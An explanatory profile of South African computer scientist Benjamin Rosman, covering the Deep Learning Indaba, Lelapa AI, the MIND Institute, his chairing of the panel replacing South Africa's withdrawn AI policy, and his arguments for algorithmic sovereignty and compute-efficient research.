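# Benjamin Rosman on building AI research in Africa and Africa's place in global AI

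## Who is Benjamin Rosman, and what has he helped to build?

Benjamin (Benji) Rosman is a South African computer scientist and a professor at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in Johannesburg. He works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs improve from data or experience instead of following hand-written rules. He has helped to start several institutions that aim to get more Africans doing that kind of research. The best known is the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly pan-African gathering that began in 2017. TIME magazine put him on its 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. He was the only South African on the list, according to SA Jewish Report's *Rosman makes list of 100 most influential in AI*.

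### Training and the laboratory at Wits

Rosman earned two honours degrees at Wits, in computer science and applied mathematics, then a master's in AI and a PhD in informatics at the University of Edinburgh, completing the PhD in 2014. Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman* lists these degrees, and the University of Edinburgh names his doctoral supervisor as Ram Ramamoorthy, who works on robot learning. The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a South African research organisation, had partly funded his PhD, and Rosman returned home to work there. By 2017 he was both a principal researcher at the CSIR and a senior lecturer at Wits.

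Rosman works on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour according to the rewards its actions bring. Much of his work is about how such a program can learn a new task faster by reusing what it learned on related ones. For example, a robot that has learned to open one door should be able to learn to open another without starting from scratch.

When Rosman returned, he "was one of the only people in Africa doing reinforcement learning," he recalled in *Professor Benji Rosman*, a 2024 profile by Wits University. He added that by 2024 a visiting expert could easily find a room full of people able to follow a talk and argue with it. This is one participant's recollection, not a count of researchers, but the publication record described below supports it.

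At Wits he runs the Robotics, Autonomous Intelligence and Learning (RAIL) Laboratory. The podcast Eye on AI (2018) called it Africa's largest machine-learning laboratory but gave no numbers. Rosman told Wits that the people he trains there work on new methods, algorithms and models. This is foundational research, which focuses on how AI works and how to build it rather than on applying existing systems. He sees no reason why a theoretical breakthrough like the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT, could not come from an African group.

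Rosman described his "blue sky" project in an early interview with AI4D, while he still divided his time between the CSIR and Wits. He wanted a pipeline that started with fundamental research in Africa, continued through applied research with some thought for ethics and society, and ended in commercial products. Most of what he has helped to set up since then fits a stage of that pipeline.

### NeurIPS and ICML

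The case for the Deep Learning Indaba started from a count of papers at one conference. Conference papers are important in machine learning because the field moves too quickly to treat conference talks as previews of journal articles, as many sciences do. Researchers submit complete papers, reviewers examine them in full, and the organisers publish the accepted ones as a permanent record. Two of the leading annual conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, abbreviated to NIPS until 2018) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning).

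Mohamed (2017), in *Strengthening African Machine Learning*, put the acceptance rate of the major computer science conferences at 15 to 20%. NeurIPS accepted 21% of 4,854 submissions in 2018, or roughly a thousand papers from the whole world, according to InstaDeep, an AI company with two papers in that year's programme.

A place among them is a credential that employers and universities everywhere recognise. The Rockefeller Foundation, which sponsored the Indaba in 2019, wrote that presenting at NeurIPS, ICML or a third conference, ICLR, can change a researcher's career by opening posts in industry and academia. Companies recruit at these conferences, and researchers meet future co-authors there. But South African institutions rewarded journal articles over conference papers, as Mohamed complained in 2017, which gave local researchers a reason to avoid these conferences.

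### How the Deep Learning Indaba began

The founders first had the idea at the end of 2016, according to *Together We Build African Artificial Intelligence* (Mohamed, Paquet and Moorosi, 2019). Eight people organised the first event. Shakir Mohamed and Ulrich Paquet worked at the AI company DeepMind and Stephan Gouws at Google. Vukosi Marivate and Nyalleng Moorosi were at the CSIR, Willie Brink at Stellenbosch University and Richard Klein at Wits, while Rosman was at both the CSIR and Wits. In *The Missing Continent*, Albert Kahira (2024) traces the movement to an email thread among the founders about the "missing continent".

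The organisers backed up the phrase by counting the papers accepted at NIPS in 2016 that had at least one author at an African research institution. They found none, and still none when they went back over ten years. The 2016 papers had more than 150 authors from the United Kingdom and more than 1,000 from American institutions. The organisers took some hope from India, whose institutions also had no paper authors at NIPS in 2006 but averaged 20 a year about a decade later.

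Mohamed conceded that the count of zero covered only accepted papers at a single conference and missed the many African researchers working abroad. A companion post, *NIPS Authors 2006* (2017), adds that the conference's country data was messy, and that a few entries listed the author's own country instead of the institution's. The count could therefore have missed an African paper, but three or four missed papers in a decade would not change the overall picture.

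The organisers responded with a teaching event. They aimed for African participation in machine learning and greater diversity in the field. Under the first aim, they wanted Africans to stop being receivers of the technology and become "owners, shapers and contributors". Marivate repeated these three roles two years later in the University of Pretoria's *Go Tsamaya Ke Go Bona* (2019), and they remain close to the mission statement in the Deep Learning Indaba's *About Us*. "Indaba" is Zulu for a gathering at which people share news, discuss common problems and give advice. "Deep learning" is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, the technique behind most recent progress in AI.

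The first Indaba ran at Wits from 10 to 15 September 2017. More than 750 people applied and almost 300 attended, from 22 African countries. The organisers combined a summer school with a research conference. Eighteen speakers gave lectures that progressed from the foundations to current research over the week, and participants wrote and tested their own code in practical sessions. They also presented 157 research posters, on subjects from malaria diagnosis to the structure of large prime numbers. Two students won trips to NIPS.

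All this cost only 1.6 million rand, then about $118,000, partly because the speakers found their own travel funding. DeepMind was the largest sponsor. The organisers recognised that, with so much money and so many speakers coming from foreign technology companies, students might conclude that a serious career meant leaving Africa.

A year later, two papers written entirely at African institutions reached the main track of NeurIPS 2018, and the Indaba's organisers believed they were the first. One came from Stellenbosch. The other was by Ofir Marom and Rosman, on "zero-shot transfer" in reinforcement learning, where a program applies what it learned in one task to a new task without further training. It is hard to credit the Indaba with Rosman's paper, since he was an established researcher who had helped to organise the event. Mohamed and colleagues had a better example in Jade Abbott and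 Laura Jane Martinus, who met at the Indaba, started a reading group and wrote their first paper, on translating between English and Setswana. They submitted it to a NeurIPS workshop, a smaller side meeting that is a common first step towards the main track.

### How it works, and how far it has grown

The yearly event still centres on teaching, with lectures, coding tutorials, workshops and posters. Several workshops became ongoing research communities, including Masakhane for African languages and SisonkeBiotik for health. The organisers have also added programmes that run throughout the year.

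One programme offers mentoring, which participants at the first two Indabas kept asking for. In 2025 it matched 135 pairs, according to the Deep Learning Indaba's *Urunana Impact Report 2025* (2026). Some mentors helped authors prepare a manuscript, and others advised teams on turning an idea into a project.

Another is a route from poster to publication. Kahira describes how he and Marivate came up with the first step over lunch before the 2022 Indaba in Tunisia. They would ask poster authors for a few written pages and give them feedback. The 2023 Indaba in Ghana drew more than 80 short papers, each of which received at least two reviews. By 2025 the organisers were running double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. They accepted 19 of about 95 papers for a permanent archive, the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*. That acceptance rate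 is similar to NeurIPS's, but the pools of submissions differ so much that the similarity is little evidence of comparable quality.

The IndabaX programme, which began in 2018, takes the model to individual countries. A local team proposes an event, with a budget and a plan for reaching people, and the Indaba gives it a small grant. In 2025 the organisers selected teams in 47 countries, and 44 held their events; the other three failed over money or organisation. The grants averaged $2,000 and the events drew about 6,000 people in total, so the Indaba spent about $15 per person, not counting any money the hosts raised themselves. Few training programmes can be that cheap. The events range from a single day to several days with a hackathon, so the 6,000 people did not all get a week's training.

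| Year and place | Attendance | IndabaX | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Johannesburg | almost 300 | not yet running | Mohamed |
| 2018, Stellenbosch | 571 accepted, from 1,298 applicants | 13 events | Mohamed and colleagues |
| 2019, Nairobi | more than 700 | 27 countries | The Rockefeller Foundation; University of Pretoria |
| 2023, Ghana | 800 | 47 countries (in 2024) | Wits University |
| 2025, Kigali | 988 in person, from 2,974 applicants | 44 events | Deep Learning Indaba |

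Sources differ on early attendance. Marivate gave 330 delegates for 2017 and 650 for 2018, possibly because he included speakers and sponsors. For 2025, the Indaba sometimes rounds its 988 up to 1,000, and it counts another 200 or more who followed online. By any count, attendance roughly tripled in eight years, and applications grew faster. Money and space limit how many people can attend. The organisers paid for 390 travel grants in 2025, and without them the gathering would be much less pan-African.

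What happened to these people afterwards is harder to establish. Those who answered the 2025 survey gave the Indaba 4.5 out of 5 for helping to shape their ideas about study and careers, but they were rating an event they had chosen to attend. The Deep Learning Indaba acknowledges that nobody had systematically gathered evidence on its longer-term effects. It now plans to survey alumni when they leave and again after six and twelve months.

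For now there are individual careers, such as that of Devon Jarvis, who began learning machine learning as a volunteer at the 2017 Indaba, went on to a doctorate, and has stayed in Africa to set up a computational neuroscience laboratory. The Deep Learning Indaba (2026) named him runner-up for its doctoral award. But an organisation's prize list records only its successes, so it doesn't show how many others took the same route and left Africa or gave up.

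Rosman has stayed involved throughout and was a trustee when iAfrikan, the event's media partner, interviewed him in Kigali in 2025. The organisers chose Lagos for the August 2026 event, with the theme "Sovereign Intelligence. African Scale". Rosman now uses similar language about national policy.

### Lelapa AI, the MIND Institute and a government post

Rosman is chief science officer of Lelapa AI, a Johannesburg company he co-founded after the Indaba and before the MIND Institute. It builds technology for African languages, which the large AI developers have mostly served badly. Marivate co-founded both Lelapa and the Indaba, and Everlyn Chimoto, who won the Indaba's 2026 doctoral award, works at Lelapa. Her thesis includes a method for discarding half of a training dataset while keeping 92% of the performance, which is useful to anyone short of computing power.

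The Machine Intelligence and Neural Discovery (MIND) Institute focuses on fundamental research. Wits launched it in November 2024 with Rosman as founding director and 34 fellows, including AI researchers, neuroanatomists, philosophers and policy experts. They study intelligence in machines, humans and animals, with projects ranging from elephant communication to how people and robots interact. IBM and Google have helped fund it. Rosman hopes other African universities will copy the model.

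His newest role is in government. Solly Malatsi, South Africa's communications minister, withdrew a draft national AI policy after journalists found that it cited fictitious academic journals, and he appointed Rosman to head the expert panel on its replacement. The CSIR dates the appointments to 1 May 2026.

When Rosman took the post, he said in Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman leads South Africa's AI policy panel* that the major risk is that Africans become "only consumers of AI systems that are built elsewhere", for other societies and their priorities. He wants South Africa and the rest of the continent to develop the skills, infrastructure and research to build AI themselves, and to help govern it.

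## Why does Rosman say Africa must build and govern AI, not only use it?

Rosman explained his fear of Africans becoming "only consumers" most fully in *SA must refine its own AI future and secure algorithmic sovereignty*, a September 2025 opinion article in Daily Maverick, several months before he took the government post. The article is mostly about South Africa, but he means its argument to apply to other African countries too.

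### Data as oil, algorithms as refineries

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) limits how organisations collect and use personal data, and Rosman considers it a commendable step towards "data sovereignty". He wants the country to go further, to what he calls algorithmic sovereignty, the capacity to design, develop, deploy and govern AI systems locally so that they serve domestic needs, laws and values. A country that buys foreign systems and regulates them well would meet only part of this definition.

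Rosman's view also differs from what many African governments mean by sovereignty. According to an analysis of Huawei's role in Africa published by Georgetown University, they tend to equate sovereignty with data localisation, which means keeping data and the machines that process it inside the country. For Rosman, stored data does little for a country without people who can build systems that use it.

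Rosman compares data in the digital economy to oil, and algorithms to refineries. In this comparison, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's LLaMA are huge, foreign-owned refineries. A country with oil but no refinery sells crude cheaply and buys back petrol at a higher price. In the same way, he argues, Africans hand over data and then pay for the AI services that foreign companies make with it.

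Rosman sees several harms in this arrangement, one of which is that the systems fit African conditions poorly. Content moderation tools from the US and Europe, which social media platforms use to decide what to remove, misclassify African political speech, silencing legitimate speakers and missing real threats in local languages. Credit-scoring systems designed for cashless economies shut out millions of people who live mainly on cash. This is plausible because a scoring system that relies on card payments and bank records has almost no data on someone who pays cash. But Rosman names no platform or lender and gives no error rates, so the article doesn't establish how common either problem is.

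Licence fees and cloud subscriptions also harm local economies by taking money out of them. Rosman worries that South Africa could lose AI services overnight if political tension rose or another government imposed sanctions, at a time when hospitals, banks, government offices and the security services increasingly rely on them. Finally, people in boardrooms in Silicon Valley, Europe or China would make decisions that affect South Africans' credit, speech and healthcare. This would be a problem even if the foreign systems worked well, since their owners could change them without asking anyone in Africa.

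Rosman proposes funding foundational research, connecting universities with industry, keeping and attracting talent, and taking a lead in the ethics and politics of AI. For the last of these, he wants South Africa to take an active part in international debates on AI governance and argue for rules that reflect African realities, because standards written elsewhere may put the country at a disadvantage. He doesn't say which existing standard does so, or what he would put in its place.

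The government's own attempt suggests that gap is hard to fill. In JURIST's *AI Sovereignty in South Africa* (2026), human rights researcher Shirley Genga looked at an earlier policy framework. Its drafters followed the principles of UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe, and added South Africa's cultural and societal values as a standard for regulating AI, which Genga considers their most distinctive contribution. But they didn't make clear which values they meant, so nobody could predict what the eventual law would require.

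### The withdrawn policy and the expert panel

The next draft failed so badly that Rosman got a chance to influence the rules. The cabinet approved this draft National AI Policy on 25 March 2026, and the government published it on 10 April, giving the public two months to comment. The drafters proposed seven new institutions, including a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board and an AI Insurance Superfund.

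Then the news outlet News24 checked the references. TechCentral reported that at least six of the 67 references cited journals that did not exist, or articles that the journals had never published. Editors at three real journals confirmed that they had never published the articles credited to them. AI text generators are known for inventing plausible references like these. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, told parliament that someone had used generative AI "irresponsibly" in drafting the policy. He had announced the draft's withdrawal on 26 April, saying in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) that the failure was "not a mere technical issue". The formal notice followed in June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

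Rosman said in MyBroadband's *Dream team to fix AI policy blunder in South Africa* (2026) that Malatsi personally approached the seven people he wanted on the expert panel. They include Vukosi Marivate, who co-founded Lelapa AI and the Deep Learning Indaba with Rosman; Alison Gillwald of the think tank Research ICT Africa; competition lawyer Heather Irvine; Tshepo Feela of the National Planning Commission; Jabu Mtsweni, the CSIR's head of cybersecurity; and cyberlaw specialist Lufuno Tshikalange.

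The panel is prominent, but its role is advisory. "We are not writing the policy," Rosman told MyBroadband. The terms of reference allow the government to ignore the panel's advice, so the eventual policy may not reflect his views. Because the technology changes quickly, he planned to focus on core principles that would outlast today's systems.

When he was appointed, Rosman told Wits University that the policy should keep people safe from harm, leave room for innovation and economic growth, and give the country lasting capability of its own. The third aim amounts to algorithmic sovereignty. He said a government would miss the opportunity if it only regulated, and might deepen inequality if it only pursued innovation.

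These aims can conflict. Suppose a health department can buy a good foreign diagnostic system now or wait three years for a local one. Buying now helps patients but takes away the local developer's most likely customer. Rosman acknowledges that balancing the aims is difficult and offers no rule for doing so. The technology investor Stafford Masie thought the withdrawn draft balanced them badly. In an open letter, he warned that the government risked "regulating away" South Africa's part in the global AI economy by putting governance ahead of investment in infrastructure.

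The replacement is running late. In June, MyBroadband gave the due date as January 2027. Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that by September Malatsi was promising cabinet a draft by the end of the financial year in March. The policy team was working towards a 30 November deadline, and the public will be able to comment only after cabinet receives the draft, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. In late November, officials told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act.

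### The Silicon Valley address

In November 2026 President Cyril Ramaphosa took a delegation of officials, academics, business people and students to California for a week. The trip was meant to strengthen South Africa's AI capabilities and attract investment, according to ITWeb's *Ramaphosa to engage US tech giants on SA’s AI future* (2026). Rosman addressed the delegation in San Jose, and SAnews reported his remarks in *SA urged to build capacity to harness AI opportunities* (2026).

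He was much more urgent than in the article, saying the next two to five years would be "among the most consequential years in the history of technology and society". He pointed to AI agents, which can use software tools and complete substantial pieces of work instead of just answering questions. He said they were still imperfect but improving at an extraordinary rate, and that others were already deciding who would own the models, control the infrastructure, collect the profits and set the rules.

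If Rosman is right about the timing, it creates a problem for his own programme. Cabinet is due to see the draft by March 2027 and public comment will follow, so South Africa is unlikely to have a final policy before the middle of that year. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will probably finish around 2030 or later, and new research institutes take even longer to produce much. This is a good reason to start now, but it also means South Africans will rely on foreign systems for most of the period whatever the government does. In the short run, the terms on which they buy those systems may matter more than anything they build.

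Rosman told the delegation that South Africa needs institutions and policies to keep increasingly powerful systems under meaningful human oversight. The country can do some of this without building AI. For example, parliament could require an official to review any automated refusal of a welfare claim, wherever the software came from. South Africa has far less say over how an American company trains and tests its next model. It would need more influence abroad to change that, and Rosman's governance proposal is meant to provide it.

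His list of risks also included cybercrime, threats to national security, the concentration of economic power and widespread disruption to employment. He was blunter about jobs later that month, saying he expects AI to cost "ridiculous numbers of jobs" but that the policy can't yet fully address this, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair*. In December, he discussed job losses again, as well as who is responsible when AI goes rogue, in TechCentral's *Benjamin Rosman on SA's AI policy, jobs and rogue AI* (2026).

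Algorithmic sovereignty would do little to prevent job losses, because an AI agent built in Johannesburg can replace a clerk as well as one built in San Francisco. Local ownership would still help by keeping more of the profit in the country, where the government could tax it and spend it on the people who lost work.

Rosman also conceded in the address that South Africa doesn't need to "build everything itself." He said the country should decide deliberately what to develop at home, where to find foreign partners, and where it must not depend on others. This position is more modest and easier to defend than the one in his earlier article, which called for South Africa to build and operate its own refineries and presented the alternative as perpetual dependence.

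### Where the oil comparison fails

Unlike oil exports, foreign use of African data doesn't by itself use up an African resource, because people can copy data. If an American company trains a model on a collection of isiZulu text, a company in Johannesburg can train on the same text the following week. The money that leaves the country goes to pay for AI services, and Rosman could make that point without comparing data to oil.

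Data can be copied, but only by people who have access to it. Bulelani Jili (2026) points out in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* that American firms dominate the applications Africans use and collect the data those applications generate. A researcher at Wits can't simply download that data. This is a real loss, but the remedy would be a law or contract that gives local researchers access, since being able to process the data locally wouldn't help if they couldn't get it.

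Models, unlike oil refineries, can also be copied. Meta has let other people download the weights of its LLaMA models (the numbers a model learns in training), and anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt a copy. This weakens the case for training a large model from scratch in South Africa but strengthens the case for having people who know how to adapt one.

The comparison with oil also leaves out Rosman's best argument for building AI locally, which is that systems built elsewhere may fit Africa poorly. A moderation system trained mostly on American English may work badly on Setswana, whereas petrol from a foreign refinery works as well in a Johannesburg car as in a Houston one.

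Luvo Grey (2025), in *Our data, our sovereignty*, thinks data is also unlike oil because a country can't trade it without exposing itself to profound risks. The US and Chinese governments both have legal powers to access data held by their technology companies, so Grey wants South Africa to own hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that cloud companies run. Owning them might protect South Africans from foreign spying, but it wouldn't help the shopkeeper with no bank record, because a badly designed credit model gives the same score wherever it runs.

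### Can the pursuit of sovereignty deepen dependence?

Jili makes a more serious objection, based on research in Kenya. Kenyan projects meant to strengthen national control still rely on foreign infrastructure, money and expertise. Chinese firms build much of the infrastructure, American firms control most of the platforms, and African workers are concentrated in poorly rewarded jobs such as labelling data. Training programmes can reinforce this pattern by bringing global technology firms into public institutions, shaping education around what those firms need, and preparing students for the lower-value jobs. Jili uses the term "skills fix" for the belief that training will solve these problems.

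This is uncomfortable for Rosman, whose institutions train people and have taken money from DeepMind, Google and IBM. He can reasonably reply that he wants Africans to do foundational research and build products, the high-value work that Jili says they are missing. He asks for funding, computing infrastructure and links to local industry as well as training. But this reply works only if graduates find such work at home. If they don't, South African taxpayers will have paid to train staff for the companies Rosman wants to depend on less.

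Jili's evidence is also limited, because it shows who controls each part of Africa's digital economy today but not whether sovereignty projects made the dependence worse. Establishing that would require knowing how Kenya would have fared without those projects. For example, a Kenyan engineer who learned to code on a Google course may now depend more on Google, or may soon start a competing company.

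### Is infrastructure enough without law?

South Africa has 61 data centres, the most of any African country, and in October 2025 the technology group Altron announced the country's first working "AI factory", a facility for training and running AI models. Genga welcomes both but argues in JURIST that they won't bring sovereignty without laws written specifically for AI. POPIA covers personal data, but not the whole life of an AI system or all the risks it can pose. She suggests learning from the EU, whose law restricts riskier uses more heavily, and from Italy, South Korea and California, without copying any of them.

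She is right that infrastructure isn't enough, and her own example shows another reason. Altron's facility is in South Africa and has a South African owner, but it still runs on chips and software from the American company Nvidia.

Her argument also challenges the link between building and governing. If parliament can make a bank explain why it refused a loan, it can do so whether the scoring software came from Cape Town or California. Rosman answers that people must be able to understand these systems in order to govern them. The withdrawn policy is a weak example of this. The department responsible for AI failed to notice that AI had invented some of the policy's references, but it could have found them quickly with a library catalogue and no technical expertise. Testing whether a credit model treats cash users fairly is a better example because it requires technical staff, though they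 need not have built the model.

### What would South Africa have to own?

In San Jose, Rosman left the choice of capabilities open, posing it to the delegation as one of five questions. The harms in his article suggest some quite different answers.

| Harm | What South Africa would need to own or control | What it could still import |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation tools misread local speech | Local-language data and tests, plus legal power over platforms | The platforms and their main models |
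| Credit scores exclude people who use cash | A scoring model and data suited to local borrowers | Chips, cloud services and general software |
| Fees flow abroad | Almost every layer, including chips | Very little |
| Foreign suppliers cut off access | Copies of model weights, computers to run them and staff to maintain them | The original training of the model |
| Distant boardrooms make the decisions | Enforceable laws, strong contracts and the ability to change suppliers | Most systems |

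Credit scoring is the easiest case for building locally because the models are small by AI standards and local lenders can choose which one to use. Content moderation is harder because a better Setswana model has no effect until a foreign platform agrees to adopt it or a regulator forces the platform to.

The government can afford to protect against a sudden loss of access if it is selective about what it protects. It could run downloaded models on local machines for hospitals and other essential services, and accept that they will often be weaker than the best foreign ones. Over several years it would still need replacement chips from abroad, but the service would not stop immediately.

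Some of the money would still go abroad, because even a South African company with its own model would be paying Nvidia or a competitor for hardware. South Africa could reduce the bill by using freely available models and local suppliers, but it would have to compare the saving with the cost of running them. Smaller African countries, with fewer data centres and trained people, would probably have to share such systems with their neighbours.

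## How does Rosman propose to keep researchers in Africa and work with little computing power?

Whichever systems South Africa decides to own, it will need people who can build and repair them, as well as computing power and data in its own languages. Rosman thinks the country has plenty of talent, though too much of it leaves. He doesn't expect South Africa ever to match the leading American companies on computing power. Most African languages also have very little digital text to train a model on.

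### Giving researchers a reason to stay

Rosman mostly wants to counter brain drain, the loss of trained people to employers and universities abroad, by creating good research jobs at home. In his 2025 Daily Maverick article he asked for long-term grants, fellowships and mentoring, and for clear ways to turn university research into local products. He also wanted South Africa to cut the bureaucracy facing researchers from elsewhere in Africa.

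Lelapa AI is partly an attempt to create such jobs. One of its founders' three guiding intentions was to provide a home for African AI talent, according to Brown CS (2023), the computer science department of Brown University in the US. This assumes that Africans who work in AI would stay, or return from abroad, if the work existed.

Lelapa's own experience suggests a middle course, which is to draw people abroad into African research without necessarily bringing them back. This may be a more realistic goal. *InkubaLM* (Tonja, Dossou and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model of the same name that Lelapa released that year. Three of the paper's eleven authors, including both lead authors, also belonged to universities in Abu Dhabi or Montreal. George Konidaris, one of Lelapa's co-founders, works at Brown.

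There is little evidence on why people leave. The most detailed recent attempt to collect some is *Talent Landscape Mapping & Pathways for the African AI/LLM Language Models Initiative* (2026) from the GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators. Its researchers emailed 333 organisations across Africa, twice each, to ask for the single biggest barrier to developing AI talent, and got 11 answers. Five people named weak links between universities and industry, four named a lack of funding for learners, one named a lack of real-world projects, and one named brain drain.

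At face value this supports Rosman, who asks for both the links and the funding. But the sample was only 11 people, and one of the participating organisations was the Deep Learning Indaba, so the survey isn't fully independent of him. It is also weak evidence of how serious brain drain is, because someone who thought it the second-biggest problem would give the same answer as someone who thought it trivial. The researchers also contacted organisations in Africa, not people who had left.

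In interviews, one participant complained that European and American universities take African talent by offering "lucrative PhD positions". Participants also mentioned politics, personal freedom and a shortage of jobs. An Egyptian interviewee said local companies have plenty of junior staff but lose experienced engineers to Europe and the Gulf, where salaries are much higher. Some of these engineers work remotely for foreign companies without moving.

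Rosman's fellowships could help with the first problem, since a funded doctorate in Johannesburg is a real alternative to one in Boston. They would do much less about the second. A mentoring network can't match a Gulf salary, and the experienced people it needs as mentors are the ones leaving.

The GSMA researchers also collected 9,937 AI job adverts from late 2025 and early 2026. South Africa had the largest share, 16%, and together with Morocco, Egypt, Nigeria and Kenya it had nearly 63%. West Africa had 21% of the adverts but 53% of the open-source AI projects. These figures don't establish where African AI talent works or whether West African programmers lack jobs nearby, because the researchers assigned projects to countries using clues such as city names and languages. A project on Twi, a Ghanaian language, could count as Ghanaian even if its programmer lived in Berlin.

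The concentration of jobs complicates Rosman's proposal to admit more researchers from the rest of the continent, because South Africa may be part of the brain drain from smaller countries. A Zimbabwean who takes a post in Johannesburg stays in Africa and can teach African students, but Zimbabwe, which has under 1% of the adverts, still loses a researcher.

### Looking for methods that need fewer chips

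Others think the shortage of equipment matters more than the shortage of people. TechCabal's *23 startups laying the groundwork for Africa's AI growth* (2025) calls infrastructure the continent's biggest constraint, citing too few data centres, unreliable power and missing datasets. The Egyptian interviewee told the GSMA's researchers that the country had no local cloud. Banks and government offices that can't send sensitive data abroad have to buy their own chips, which makes every project more expensive.

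Foreign companies are building more computing capacity in South Africa. President Ramaphosa has celebrated multibillion-rand commitments from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but according to an opinion article in Daily Maverick (2026), foreign cloud facilities on South African soil don't give South Africans ownership or control. That lack of control is relevant to Rosman's worry about a sudden loss of access, though it matters less to a doctoral student who only needs to rent chips for a week.

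Rosman would rather look for AI methods that need less computing power than try to close the hardware gap. "We can't beat OpenAI at their game," he said in MyBroadband's *One area where South Africa can compete* (2026), because South Africa could never feasibly get enough computing power to do so. His model is the human brain, which he told TechCentral runs on about as much power as a lightbulb and can solve a problem using the energy in a banana or a sandwich.

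The brain shows that intelligence can run on very little power, but computer chips work very differently and may not be able to match its efficiency. Even if they can, researchers may not be close to knowing how.

Rosman recommends efficiency partly because South Africa is short of chips, which is also in some tension with his dislike of being asked for the "African angle" on AI. He told TIME that nobody asks what the American angle is, and he rejects the idea that Africans can contribute only applications or data. I think the two positions are compatible, since everyone who trains a model wants to do it more cheaply, but that also means South Africans will have plenty of competition.

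### How the MIND Institute works

Rosman pursues this research mainly through the MIND Institute. Only about a third of its fellows work on AI, and the rest include psychologists and game designers. Rosman told Carew (2025), in *Meeting of minds at Wits' AI institute*, that people expect a huge building with a million computers in it. At the time, the institute had no building, and he didn't plan to buy its fellows better computers or laboratories.

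MIND holds weekly seminars and roughly monthly workshops, and gives small seed grants to teams from different disciplines. Rosman wants the projects to be "something crazy and different", and would be satisfied if one or two led somewhere. One fellow is modelling the brain stem, which AI researchers have mostly ignored, hoping to find more efficient ways to compute. Medical researchers are dissecting the brains of different animals to look for structures that nobody has yet tried to copy in software. Other projects have little to do with efficiency. For example, Victoria Williams and colleagues gave language models standard tests of cognitive empathy, the ability to understand another person's state of mind, and found the models did better than humans, including psychology students.

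Small grants make sense for an institute with little money because exploring an early idea costs little. Later work costs more because many techniques that improve a small model stop helping in a large one. A researcher at MIND with a promising method would eventually need a lot of compute, or a partner who has it, to show that the method works in large models too.

The project on sleep is a good example of the approach. It starts from a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights. Training adjusts those weights to reduce errors on the current examples, without protecting the settings that earlier tasks depended on. If someone trains a network on isiZulu and then only on Sesotho, its isiZulu will probably get worse.

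The usual way to keep a network from forgetting what it has learned is to keep mixing old examples in with the new ones, but retraining on them uses extra compute. Animals learn throughout their lives without forgetting so badly, and sleep seems to help them consolidate memories. A group of MIND fellows is asking whether some equivalent of rest could do the same for an AI model. In a related project, researchers simulate sleep deprivation in a language model to find out how it fails. Rosman described both projects in the interviews but reported no results.

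Forgetting matters especially to people who adapt other companies' models. In *Lugha-Llama*, Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025) further trained Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters (weights), on text that was mostly in African languages. Its score on a set of maths problems in English fell from 16.0% to 11.2%. That is a drop of only 12 questions out of 250, so some of it may be chance. When they replaced 40% of the new text with mathematical documents, the score recovered to 15.2%. If a model could keep its maths without the extra documents, the researchers could use all their compute for African languages.

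### Who gains from efficiency?

MzansiLM, a model from the University of Cape Town, is an example of what researchers can already do with few chips. In *MzansiText and MzansiLM*, Lombard, Mawere and colleagues (2026) describe training it from scratch on four Nvidia A100 chips in about 27 hours. It has 125 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, and its training text covers all eleven of South Africa's official written languages.

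They then trained MzansiLM further on a single task, turning structured facts into isiXhosa sentences. It scored 20.65 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a program's sentences match ones that people wrote. Aya, a model with about a hundred times as many parameters, scored 8.9. But MzansiLM scored zero without the extra training, and also when they trained it on many tasks at once. Aya was clearly better at writing isiXhosa headlines.

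This suggests that a small team can build a good tool for one job but not a general assistant. Buzaaba and colleagues noted that even adapted open models with billions of parameters were far behind GPT-4 on questions requiring knowledge and reasoning in African languages. GPT-4's developer had vastly more compute, and scale still matters a great deal for general ability.

Suppose MIND finds and publishes a method that halves the cost of training. A group at Wits could then train a model twice as large on the same budget, but so could OpenAI, and the gap between them would stay the same. OpenAI might even benefit more, since it has the engineers to adopt the method quickly and the chips to use it on a much larger scale.

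So efficiency is a poor way for South Africa to overtake the United States, unless the method works only for small models or the country keeps it secret. It is a much better way to make useful things affordable. Software that transcribes Setswana can meet a clinic's needs if it is accurate and runs on a cheap computer, even if OpenAI has something better. Rosman talks about competing with the leading countries, but his case for algorithmic sovereignty depends mostly on this more modest benefit.

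### Why is there so little text?

Methods that need less computing power can't make up for text that doesn't exist. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and many lack the digital data that AI models learn from, as Rosman explained in eNCA's *AI in South Africa*. Lombard and colleagues' collection, MzansiText, shows how uneven the supply is even within one fairly wealthy country. They counted text in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads.

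| Language | People who speak it at home | Training tokens | Tokens per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 6.4 million | 2,476 million | 389 |
| isiZulu | 14.6 million | 320 million | 22 |
| isiXhosa | 9.8 million | 152 million | 16 |
| Setswana | 5.0 million | 10 million | 2 |
| Sepedi | 6.0 million | 6.7 million | 1.1 |
| isiNdebele | 1.0 million | 0.8 million | 0.8 |

Afrikaans and Sepedi have similar numbers of speakers, but the researchers found about 370 times as much usable text in Afrikaans. They tried to balance the languages by limiting Afrikaans and English to a quarter of the training data each, but the model got worse. Much of the available text is also poor. After removing duplicates and low-quality material, they kept only 27% of the words they had taken from Lelapa's own collection.

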